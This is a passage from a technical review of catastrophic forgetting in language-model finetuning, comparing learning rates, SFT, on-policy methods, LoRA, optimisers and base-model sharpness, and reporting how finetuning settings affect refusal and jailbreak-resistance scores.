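Joshi and colleagues matched their runs on the new task's score, not on training loss, and changed the batch size along with the learning rate, so their experiments are weaker evidence that step size alone is responsible than those of Rofin and colleagues. They are still good evidence that SFT can avoid most forgetting.

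### What on-policy training still gains

RL still has some advantages in the table. On the 1B model, GRPO learned more MMLU than low-rate SFT while forgetting less. On the 8B model, it gained three more points on IFEval with about the same retention. Chen and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic game, where GRPO raised Llama 8B's score by 60.4 points and SFT raised it by 25.5. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown because the published SFT answers contained no written reasoning, so the gap there remains.

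Self-distillation finetuning (SDFT) is a second on-policy method. The model writes an answer and is trained to match the next-token probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself that can see the correct answer. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, SDFT and SFT did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on older abilities, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When older abilities could fall by at most three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT only 7.3.

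SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe. Training with it takes about 1.9 times as many resources, or 1.3 times as many when testing is included.

But on-policy training doesn't remove the effect of the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues swept the same rates for SFT and SDFT, and higher rates increased forgetting under both. On chemistry, choosing settings only by the new task's score improved that score little for SDFT and lowered its older abilities by a further 3.2 points, compared with 7.1 points for SFT. This kind of sweep separates the effect of the learning rate from that of the objective, because it varies the rate within each objective. The two losses measure different things, so researchers can't match training loss across objectives and have to match scores on the new task instead.

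The KL result might also be compatible with a step-size effect, because KL divergence from the base model is an outcome of training, not a setting, and a high learning rate could increase it. Researchers could check this by measuring the divergence in SFT runs that reach the same loss at different learning rates. Chen and colleagues found that this divergence wasn't always linked to forgetting in their experiments.

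### More steps, smaller batches

In matched-loss comparisons, the runs with the most steps forget the least, so the extra steps of a slow run don't cause the forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting began early in training, so training for too long isn't the main cause either.

Extra steps don't always make up for a low rate either. In their experiments, a third pass through the data at a low rate slightly improved performance on the new task, but it was still worse than after two passes at a higher rate. When this happens, no low-rate run matches the loss of the best high-rate run, so the two rates can be compared at equal loss only if that loss is higher.

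Batch size affects both the noise in each step and the number of steps in a pass over the data. Rofin and colleagues kept it fixed, as did Marek and colleagues in their language experiments, so it can't explain the ordering of learning rates in either set of runs. Joshi and colleagues compared batch sizes and found that, at learning rates below the level where forgetting became severe, batches of 16 matched or beat larger ones on the new task with no additional forgetting.

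In their tool experiment, two passes through the 4,046 training examples took about 506 steps in the low-rate run, with batches of 16, and 126 steps in the high-rate run, with batches of 64. The learning rate times the number of steps was nearly the same, at 0.0051 and 0.0063. Because the number of passes was fixed, the ratio of learning rate to batch size differed by the same factor. In Smith and colleagues' theory of SGD, that ratio sets the strength of the hidden penalty from minibatch noise. Total training and this penalty therefore differed little between the runs, while the size of individual steps differed fivefold and scores on the older abilities differed by more than nine points. For MMLU on the 8B model, the ratio was even 1.6 times higher in the run that forgot less.

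AdamW complicates this argument because, if noise dominates the gradients, its rescaling cancels most of the noise reduction from larger batches. In that case, by the earlier η√n estimate, the high-rate tool run moved about 2.5 times as far at random, so noise could still account for some of the difference.

A cleaner test would copy Smith and colleagues' experiment with image networks, which took several small steps on each batch before moving to the next. In SFT, this would keep the data, their order and the number of passes the same, and change only the step size. Otherwise, a slow run may pass through the data many more times, and part of its low training loss may come from memorising the examples. Matching the loss on unseen finetuning examples as well would show whether this matters.

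Rounding could also be mistaken for an effect of the learning rate. Many finetuning runs use bfloat16, which keeps only about two to three decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so if a weight of that size is stored in bfloat16, rounding erases a step of 0.00001 but not one of 0.00005. A low-rate run might then preserve old abilities partly because many weights never move. Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding explained why RL seemed to change only a few weights. When they switched to the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the changes were no longer confined to a few weights. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain their forgetting results, but repeating a learning-rate comparison in float32 would be an easy precaution.

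### Equal loss and equal distance

Runs with equal loss can end at different distances from the base model, so high-rate runs might forget more only because they end further away. Testing this requires measuring the distance.

Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that would not require testing older abilities. They tracked the training loss and how far the weights moved from the base model, measured as the sum of the absolute parameter changes, the straight-line distance and the largest single change. They took each of these distances both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the weights. None of the measures differed noticeably between the settings that caused severe forgetting and those that did not.

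The weights therefore seem to have moved roughly equal distances in these runs, which counts against distance as a cause. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their small network, where three measures of weight change predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58. Some of their runs showed large weight changes without forgetting, and others showed forgetting after small changes.

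Distance can fail to predict forgetting because the direction of movement matters. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the rise in the pretraining loss after a change Δθ as

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The approximation assumes that pretraining ended near a minimum and that finetuning changes the weights only a little. If the pretraining loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a movement of length 1 raises it by 5 in the first direction and by 0.05 in the second. Two finetuned models can be equally far from the base model and still differ a hundredfold in how much they have forgotten.

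The feature angles that Rofin and colleagues measured separated runs with high learning rates from runs with low ones, which suggests that the direction of change depends on the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in internal activations predicted forgetting poorly, with an R² of about 0.5, but they compared different training objectives, whereas Rofin and colleagues kept the objective fixed. A direct test would compare checkpoints that match in both training loss and distance from the base model. If the checkpoints trained at high learning rates still forgot more, only the direction of movement could account for it.

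### The optimiser

Different optimisers take different steps at the same learning rate, so some of the forgetting attributed to step size may depend on the optimiser. Liu and colleagues pretrained the small language model GPT-2 with either AdamW or Muon, a newer optimiser that limits how much an update to a weight matrix can stretch any input. They then finetuned each model with both optimisers on mathematics, instructions and code, searching over learning rates each time. Finetuning with the pretraining optimiser always gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Plain SGD could learn the new tasks reasonably well, but it caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

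The advantage did not come from AdamW being better in general. The Muon-pretrained model started with a lower loss on its pretraining text, 2.974 against 3.010, and it forgot less when Muon also did the finetuning.

Their explanation is that an optimiser shapes the model's internal activations so that its own later updates do less harm. AdamW tends to produce sparse inputs to each layer, with a few large values and many near zero. If an AdamW step changes every weight in a layer by η, up or down, each output of the layer can change by at most η times the sum of the absolute input values. An input of Euclidean length 1 has a sum of 2 if it consists of four values of 0.5, and a sum of 10 if it consists of 100 values of 0.1. The same step can therefore change the output five times as much for the dense input. A model pretrained with Muon has denser activations, so AdamW's updates do more damage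 to it.

The choice of optimiser has an effect in addition to that of the step size. Liu and colleagues swept the learning rate for each optimiser, so the difference between optimisers isn't simply due to one taking steps that are too large. Among AdamW runs, a lower rate still reduced forgetting. Comparing optimisers at one shared rate can't separate the two effects. An experimenter needs to use the pretraining optimiser throughout and vary only the rate, or sweep the rate separately for each optimiser.

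### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular way to finetune with fewer computing resources. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W + γBA, where γ is a constant. Earlier research found that LoRA learns less than full finetuning but also forgets less, and a natural explanation is its small number of trainable parameters.

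Liu and colleagues could reproduce this finding when they picked only the learning rate that was best for the new task. But when they considered all the rates, for every LoRA checkpoint in their GPT-2 experiments, some full-finetuning checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. On Llama-2-7B, full finetuning with AdamW also gave a better trade-off than LoRA. Lowering the learning rate of full finetuning gave much the same benefit that had been credited to LoRA.

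Comparing LoRA and full finetuning at the same nominal learning rate isn't fair either. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested both methods on Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full finetuning. One reason is that B starts at zero and A starts with small random values, so the first step changes the product BA only slightly. With 32 columns in B, γ = 1 and 4,096 inputs to the layer, a typical weight changes by roughly 0.05η on the first step, compared with about η in full finetuning. In some settings, LoRA also did worse than full finetuning as the batch size grew, so using the same large batch for both can put LoRA at a disadvantage.

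This may partly explain why LoRA learned less in one of Marek and colleagues' comparisons, where every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. It doesn't explain why LoRA also forgot more in that comparison, since smaller effective steps should have protected the old abilities.

Unequal tuning is common in this field. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for LoRA and nine of its variants, all ten reached similar accuracy, usually within 1–2 percentage points, though some variants needed rates ten times lower than others. The variants with the largest Hessian eigenvalues at the start of finetuning generally needed the lowest rates, as expected from the stability threshold. The experiments measure performance on the new task, not forgetting, but they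 show that a difference in learning rate can easily be mistaken for a difference between methods.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also gives direct evidence that LoRA's structure has an effect of its own. It reports that LoRA adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions, and that full finetuning does not. LoRA forgot less overall, and these directions caused most of the forgetting that did occur. Scaling them down after training made the model much better at predicting pretraining text and barely affected its performance on the new task.

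Researchers could test whether LoRA's learning rate affects the intruder dimensions by finetuning at several rates, stopping each run at the same training loss and measuring the dimensions. If they shrank as the rate fell, the learning rate would explain part of LoRA's forgetting. If they stayed the same, the low-rank structure would be the more likely cause.

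## Does the curvature of the base model decide how much the step size matters?

The experiments so far mostly compared learning rates on a single base model. But the same rate can do more damage to some base models than to others, and the leading explanation is that their curvature differs. Rofin and colleagues trace this difference to pretraining, where developers usually lower the learning rate in the late stages. The lower rate raises the stability threshold and lets sharpness increase. A finetuning step then affects a sharper base model as a larger step would affect a flatter one, so the sharper model drifts further and forgets more. If this is right, the base model determines which finetuning rates count as large, and developers can reduce forgetting before finetuning starts.

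### Longer pretraining, weaker finetuned models

The chain is meant to explain catastrophic overtraining, a term Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They finetuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, trying several learning rates on each and keeping the model that did best on the finetuning task. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but its finetuned versions got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. After finetuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on the ARC science questions. The 3-trillion checkpoint did about as well as one trained on half as many tokens.

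The effect depended on the task and the model. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining improved its skill with images but made it forget more of its other abilities. OLMo-7B showed no decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, against about 3,000 for the smaller model, so OLMo-7B may not have been pretrained for long enough to show the effect.

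These checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more text and trained at lower rates. To remove the difference in final learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters, without finetuning. The same amount of noise raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on pretraining text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Beyond a certain length of pretraining, this extra sensitivity outweighed the benefit of the additional training.

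Finetuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, and at higher rates the turning point came earlier in pretraining. Choosing the best rate for each model helped only in some cases. On four of six finetuning datasets, very long pretraining still led to worse perplexity on pretraining text after finetuning, and on two of the six it led to worse results on the finetuning task.

Although every run ended at a rate of zero, the decay lasted longer in the longer runs. On the cosine schedule used, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last 20% of the run, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest. Sharpness therefore also had much more time to rise at low rates in the longer runs.

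Springer and colleagues also offer a theory in which longer pretraining can raise curvature without any learning-rate decay. A two-layer linear network learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise. If the noise has standard deviation γ and the network has d inputs, learning the feature adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss caused by noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1 this is 2σ, so learning any feature with σ below 2 raises the noisy network's loss. As in the product problem, a network that multiplies its layers has higher curvature when its weights are larger, and it needs larger weights to represent more features.

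In the same network, finetuning can do harm at any learning rate. Suppose a weak feature has strength 1 in the pretraining task and 3 in the finetuning task. If pretraining stops before the network learns this feature, finetuning leaves it at zero, and the feature adds 1² = 1 to the pretraining loss. If pretraining continues until the network learns it, finetuning moves it from 1 to 3, and the feature adds (3 − 1)² = 4. The network with longer pretraining ends up worse at the pretraining task, and this calculation does not depend on the size of the finetuning steps.

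### Sharpness across pretraining checkpoints

Calculating the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is impractical for models with billions of parameters, so Rofin and colleagues used a proxy. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every parameter and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the noise. In a model with 14 million parameters, where they could calculate the true sharpness, the proxy followed it closely through pretraining. For small noise, the proxy is roughly proportional to the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It therefore measures average curvature, which could in principle change while the curvature in the sharpest direction stays the same.

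The proxy rose during pretraining in all five language models they examined. The most informative were Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, the proxy stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Because the steep rise began when the developers chose to lower the rate, the amount of text alone is unlikely to have caused it.

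Rofin and colleagues then finetuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for 500 steps each. At high finetuning rates, later checkpoints forgot more. In SmolLM3, both forgetting and feature drift increased suddenly at the point where the pretraining rate began to fall. In OLMo, individual finetuning steps from later checkpoints were more likely to overshoot the lowest loss along their path, and the feature angle grew faster with step size. Raising the learning rate on a single checkpoint had the same two effects.

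In the one-parameter loss, the drift per unit of loss removed was 1/(1 − α/2), where α is the learning rate times the curvature. Tripling the curvature raises this ratio from 1.05 to 1.18 when α starts at 0.1, and from 1.33 to 4 when α starts at 0.5. This suggests that a sharper base model would make little difference at a low finetuning rate and a large difference at a high one.

The experiment compared the checkpoints after 500 steps of finetuning, not at equal loss. By then, a sharper checkpoint may have fitted the finetuning data more or less closely than a flatter one, so the experiment does not show that sharper models forget more at equal loss.

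Rofin and colleagues also tested directly whether lowering the learning rate raises sharpness. They took SmolLM3 at step 3.8 million of its pretraining and trained it for 2,000 more steps. One run kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. They expected sharpness to rise in the second run, but it was similar in both and seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different dataset disturbed it. The first explanation is plausible, because 1,000 steps is less than 0.03% of the training that came before. But sharpness rose at once when Cohen and colleagues cut the step size, though they used a small network and full-batch training. I think the result is weak evidence against the link between learning-rate decay and sharpness.

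 Rofin and colleagues themselves say that they cannot claim causality.

### Changing the base model's curvature on purpose

Experiments that change the pretraining recipe are better evidence, because their base models differ by design. Watts and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. They finetuned each model at many learning rates and compared base models at equal loss on held-out finetuning examples, measuring forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss.

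One recipe was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Each SAM step moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss stays low nearby, but it roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Finetuning on the code dataset StarCoder raised the pretraining loss of a 60-million-parameter model by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM also helped when the two base models had the same pretraining loss, so it does not work merely by slowing training down.

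The other two recipes kept AdamW and changed only the learning rate. Raising the peak rate, up to ten times the value that gave the best base model, steadily reduced forgetting. Shortening the final decay also helped. The base model had the lowest loss when the decay took up 20% of the run, but the trade-off between learning and forgetting was best at 5%, the shortest decay tested.

AdamW models became more fragile as the token budget grew, but Watts and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate separately for each budget. For the 60-million-parameter model, the tuned rate fell from 10⁻³ at 12 billion tokens to 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 192 billion. The growing fragility could therefore come from the extra tokens, the lower rate or both.

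To test SAM at a larger scale, they took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. The two models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on ten benchmarks. After finetuning to the same loss, the SAM model had forgotten 31% less than the AdamW model on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, 22% less on StackMathQA and 35% less on Tülu 3.

The paper is inconsistent about the fourth dataset, MusicPile. The results passage describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets but gives no figure for MusicPile, while the conclusion states that SAM did not reduce forgetting there. The conclusion seems safer to rely on. MusicPile was one of the datasets on which SAM helped the smaller models most, so gains at 60 million parameters do not always carry over to a billion.

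SAM also made the model more robust to compression, which changes the parameters without any finetuning. Storing each parameter in 4 bits lowered the AdamW model's average from 43.2 to 38.9 and the SAM model's to 40.6, a 40% smaller drop if both are measured from 43.2. However, about 80% of the difference between the compressed models comes from one benchmark, the school mathematics test GSM8K, where the AdamW model scored 21.6 and the SAM model 35.2.

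Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, removed the decay altogether. They pretrained models with one and eight billion parameters at a constant rate after warmup, and compared them with models whose rate fell to zero or to 10% of its peak on one of three schedules. They finetuned every model on Tülu 3 at a wide range of rates and kept the best result. Some models also had mid-training, an extra stage on more carefully chosen text. The table shows how many points the constant-rate model scored above or below the best decayed model:

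| Model | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains after SFT are small but consistent, and the comparison is strict because the constant-rate model is compared with the best of several models trained with decayed rates. The scores combine instruction following with knowledge and other skills, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from less forgetting.

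Yano and colleagues measured curvature by estimating the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which was two to three times higher in the decayed models on both pretraining and finetuning text. Across the seven schedules they tried for the 1B model, higher curvature went with lower scores after SFT (a correlation of −0.71). With seven points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

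### How curvature turns movement into forgetting

Liu and colleagues' approximation of forgetting, ½ΔᵀHΔ, uses the total change Δ that finetuning makes to the parameters and the Hessian H of the pretraining loss L. It comes from expanding L around the base model's parameters θ:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

After long pretraining the gradient ∇L is small, so the middle term is negligible. Writing κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖² for the curvature along the direction of the change gives

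forgetting ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ

If finetuning moves the parameters a distance of 0.5 along a direction with curvature 8, the pretraining loss rises by 1. Doubling the curvature makes the rise 2, while doubling the distance makes it 4. If the distance grows in proportion to the learning rate, doubling the rate raises the pretraining loss as much as quadrupling the curvature would.

At equal finetuning loss, forgetting also depends on the curvature of the finetuning loss. Suppose both losses have curvature 1 along the direction in which the parameters change, and finetuning has to remove a loss of 0.5. The parameters then move a distance of 1, and the pretraining loss rises by 0.5. If both curvatures double, the parameters need to move only 0.71, and the pretraining loss still rises by 0.5. If only the curvature of the pretraining loss doubles, it rises by 1. So by this formula, a base model that is sharper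 by the same factor on both losses does not forget more at matched finetuning loss. For it to forget more, the pretraining loss has to have sharpened more than the finetuning loss, or the run has to move further than necessary, for instance by overshooting.

Watts and colleagues checked the formula on 60-million-parameter models finetuned on StarCoder, using the actual Δ from each run. It usually overestimated the pretraining loss after finetuning, so it works as a rough upper limit. It was accurate at low finetuning rates but increasingly loose at higher ones, which cause the most forgetting. It was also looser for models with longer pretraining, and tighter for models pretrained with SAM or with a high peak rate.

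They also measured κ after finetuning at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. κ rose with the length of pretraining, though more slowly for SAM models, and fell steadily as the peak pretraining learning rate rose. They conclude that flatter models forget less because the loss curves less along the path of finetuning, not because finetuning moves them a shorter distance. But the path depends on the base model, so κ describes a base model together with one finetuning run.

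### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues developed critical sharpness, a measure of curvature that takes little enough compute to use on large models. They find the smallest learning rate at which a step in the next training direction would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by that learning rate.

A line search finds the critical rate without computing any second derivatives. For the one-parameter loss with curvature 10, it should find 0.2. Suppose the first guess is 0.15. The loss falls at that rate, so the search doubles it to 0.3. The loss rises there, so the critical rate must lie between the two. The search then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range. The loss rises at 0.225, falls at 0.188, rises at 0.206 and falls at 0.197. The range is now narrow enough to stop, and its midpoint, 0.202, gives a critical sharpness of 9.9. The search took six evaluations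 of the loss, and Kalra and colleagues typically needed five or six.

On a quadratic loss, critical sharpness under gradient descent is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the gradient's squared component along each eigenvector. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1 and the gradient points equally along both eigenvectors, the critical sharpness is 10.5. It can therefore be well below the sharpness, but it measures the curvature in the direction training is moving.

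In the small language models described earlier, critical sharpness followed the same course as the rescaled sharpness. Kalra and colleagues also measured it in OLMo-2 7B, using the published checkpoints. It dropped early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. This confirms that sharpening happens in a large model, but the learning rate fell throughout both stages, so the effect of decay cannot be separated from that of more training. Kalra and colleagues also had to use batches about 60 times smaller than the originals and rebuild the optimiser's running averages, which were not available.

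A variant of the measure relates more directly to forgetting. It is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the finetuning direction would raise the loss on pretraining text. When Kalra and colleagues trained OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of mathematics and pretraining text, GSM8K scores improved most above this rate, while scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, held up best below it. So a measurement on the base model gave some indication of which finetuning rates would be too large.

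This limit depends on how well the two tasks' gradients agree as well as on curvature. On a quadratic loss, it equals 2(Δ·g)/(ΔᵀHΔ), where Δ is now the direction of the step and g is the gradient of the pretraining loss. If the gradients agree half as much, Δ·g halves and so does the limit, even at the same curvature. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the measured sharpness of the pretraining loss was about ten times that of the other tasks, and some of that difference may reflect disagreement between the tasks.

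### Other differences between sharp and flat base models

The evidence that the pretraining learning rate affects curvature is fairly strong. Yano and colleagues changed the schedule, and Watts and colleagues changed the peak rate. In both cases, curvature moved in the direction expected from the edge of stability, except in the short SmolLM3 run.

Showing that curvature causes the forgetting is harder, because any recipe that changes curvature changes other things too. Yano and colleagues' constant-rate models, for example, finished pretraining with a higher loss, by 0.127 for the 8B model. Part of this extra loss may come from noise and oscillations that fade once the learning rate drops. Finetuning at a low rate could then supply the decay that pretraining left out and lower the loss for reasons unrelated to forgetting. This could explain how constant-rate models catch up with models pretrained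 with decay, but not why they end up ahead of them.

The best argument for curvature is that SAM and a higher peak learning rate, despite their different side effects, both lowered the curvature along the finetuning path and reduced forgetting. They also made models more robust to compression and random noise, where the finetuning learning rate plays no role. Limited capacity can't explain the differences in forgetting and robustness, since the models compared were the same size and were pretrained on the same number of tokens.

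But long pretraining changes more than curvature. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that GPT-style models can gradually lose the ability to learn new material, even when the pretraining data stay the same. As this happened, the models' weights grew, more of their internal units became nearly inactive, and some attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) collapsed. Larger models lost this ability later. These findings concern learning new tasks rather than forgetting old ones, but any of these changes could also affect how a model responds to finetuning.

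It is also unclear how much of catastrophic overtraining comes from learning-rate decay and how much from the extra tokens. Rofin and colleagues attribute it mainly to decay. The sharpness of SmolLM3 and Apertus stayed flat at a constant rate, which supports this view. However, Springer and colleagues' linear theory predicts that sensitivity grows even without decay. Pretraining several models for different lengths at a constant rate, then decaying the rate over the same number of steps in each, would separate the two effects.

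If the quadratic formula held exactly, halving a base model's curvature would halve forgetting at every finetuning rate. The gap in forgetting between high-rate and low-rate runs would also halve, but the ratio would stay the same. A flatter base model would therefore forget less with a large step, but a small step would still be better for limiting forgetting. The comparisons by Watts and colleagues do not settle whether this holds in practice, because they use the best finetuning settings for each base model instead of the same rates for all of them.

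## Which solution is preferable, and how to choose the learning rate

Most developers finetune a base model that someone else pretrained, so they can't change its curvature, but they can choose the learning rate. In most experiments so far, a lower rate left the model closer to the base model and with more of its abilities, so the low-rate solution is better for a developer who needs those abilities. It can be worse for one whose model has to learn a lot of new material, and in some experiments the higher rate did better on general tests too.

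### Scoring gains and losses together

Joshi and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B for two passes on each of three tasks: chemistry questions, software tool use, and questions from the American bar exam. For each task they tried all 21 combinations of seven learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and three batch sizes. They used nine tests to measure abilities the model had before finetuning, including programming, mathematics, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

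Their main rule for choosing a setting is to maximise a joint score:

joint score = gain on the new task − drop in the average of the nine older tests

Both parts are in percentage points. A second rule sets a limit on the drop, for example two points, and picks the largest gain within it. The usual rule looks only at the new task. The table shows the gain that SFT achieved under each rule, with the drop in brackets for the first and last:

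| Task | Joint score | Drop of at most 2 | Drop of at most 3 | New task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 (1.4) | 34.6 | 35.6 | 36.8 (8.5) |
| Tool use | 28.5 (2.8) | 25.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 (2.8) |
| Bar exam | 23.3 (9.9) | 7.3 | 7.3 | 23.3 (9.9) |

Choosing the setting by new-task score alone, rather than by joint score, gained 2.2 more points on chemistry but lost 7.1 more points of older ability, so the joint score was 28.3 instead of 33.2. On tool use, both rules picked the same setting, and older ability dropped only slightly. On the bar exam, every setting that taught the model much also made it forget a lot, so the choice depends on how much older ability one is willing to lose.

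The joint score weights a point of older ability and a point on the new task equally. A developer who disagrees can multiply the drop in older ability by a weight w. On chemistry, the new-task choice is better only if w is below 2.2/7.1, or about 0.3. On the bar exam, the setting with the 23.3-point gain is preferable to the one with the 7.3-point gain unless w exceeds about 2. The developer of a legal research tool might accept a ten-point drop in general skills that the developer of a general chatbot probably wouldn't.

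Older abilities can include those learned in an earlier round of finetuning. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in both rounds, the model reached 64.26% on tool use but forgot most of its chemistry. When they lowered the rate to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 32 to 16 in the second round only, it learned tool use and kept its chemistry.

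### Testing 4 settings instead of 21

A full sweep takes a lot of compute, since it means training 21 models and running nine tests on each. Joshi and colleagues propose a binary search that starts with the smallest batch size, 16, and the middle of the seven learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵. If older abilities drop by more than two points, the search moves to the lower rates, and otherwise to the higher ones. It tests the middle of the remaining rates and repeats until none are left. It then takes the tested setting with the best joint score and tries the next larger batch size at the same rate. If that doesn't improve the score, the search ends.

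The tool task shows how this works. The best setting in the full sweep was a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16, and the search found it. With seven rates, there is only one way to get there:

1. The search tests 3 × 10⁻⁵. The drop is above two points, so it moves down.
2. It tests 10⁻⁵. The gain is 25.1 points and the drop is below two, so it moves up.
3. It tests 2 × 10⁻⁵, the only rate left between the two. The gain is 28.5 and the drop 2.8, which gives the best joint score of the three.
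4. It tests 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 32, finds no improvement and stops.

The search also found the best setting for chemistry, again with four tests. On the bar exam, its joint score was 2.72 points below the full sweep's. The best rate there was 5 × 10⁻⁵, which the search would have tested second if the drop at 3 × 10⁻⁵ had been within the limit. The drop must have exceeded the limit, so the search moved to lower rates and never tried higher ones.

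The search fails because its criterion differs from the joint score. It lowers the rate after any drop of more than two points, but the joint score improves when a drop of 9.9 points comes with a gain of 23.3. This difference doesn't matter to a developer who really does have a limit of two points. A developer who cares about the joint score should raise the limit when the new task is hard to learn, or test at least one rate above the one at which the search began to go lower.

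Joshi and colleagues also tested whether three of the nine older tests could replace the full set. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 led to the same choice on chemistry as all nine tests. Twelve of those 23, including the set that combines general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, also led to the same choices on tool use and the bar exam, and the other 11 lowered the joint score by at most 1.4 points. Smaller sets work because most of the older abilities fell and rose together across settings.

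### Refusals and other abilities that an average can hide

At the highest learning rate, scores fell most on tests where the model writes a free-form answer, by about 20 to 49 points depending on the task and the training method. Scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8 points. The free-form tests include two safety tests, which measure whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals).

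The next table shows SFT scores at the settings with the best joint score:

| Test | Before finetuning | Chemistry, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Tool use, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Bar exam, 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | 72.3 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 52.9 |
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 50.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 10.7 |

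General knowledge hardly changed even after the bar exam run, which cut resistance to jailbreaks in half, so a developer who tested only multiple-choice knowledge would have seen no problem. The sweep within each task isolates the effect of the learning rate, but comparisons between columns don't, because the training data also differs.

Each test counts for a ninth of the average, so the 12-point fall in refusals after the bar exam run lowers the joint score by only 1.3 points. It therefore makes sense to set a separate limit for safety. If refusals may fall by at most three points, for example, the chemistry setting passes with a fall of 2.1, but the tool setting fails with 3.5 and the bar exam setting fails with 12.

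On-policy training didn't solve this. On chemistry, self-distillation finetuning worked best at the same learning rate and batch size as SFT, but it did worse than SFT on both safety tests, scoring 73.0 on refusals and 13.4 on jailbreaks.

Safety can suffer even when the finetuning data are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the loss of refusals coincides with drift in the internal representations that control them. Rofin and colleagues measured a similar drift in features, which was larger at higher learning rates when training loss was equal. If refusal features drift in the same way, lower rates should protect them. A direct test would measure the refusal features in runs that reach the same loss at different rates.

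The learning rate also affects how well safety defences work. *AsFT* (2025) compares its own defence, which restricts the direction of weight updates, with SafeInstr and BEA, which work through the training data. SafeInstr and BEA did well only in a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful answers increased quickly outside it. The *AsFT* defence worked over a wider range. Developers who change the learning rate to improve the new task should therefore recheck any defence they tested at the old rate.

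### Leaving the pretrained region on purpose

Some developers want the model to move away from its pretrained state. Kalra and colleagues give a way to estimate the step size this requires. It uses the critical learning rate at which a finetuning step starts to raise another loss, such as the loss on pretraining text. They call 2 divided by this rate the relative critical sharpness.

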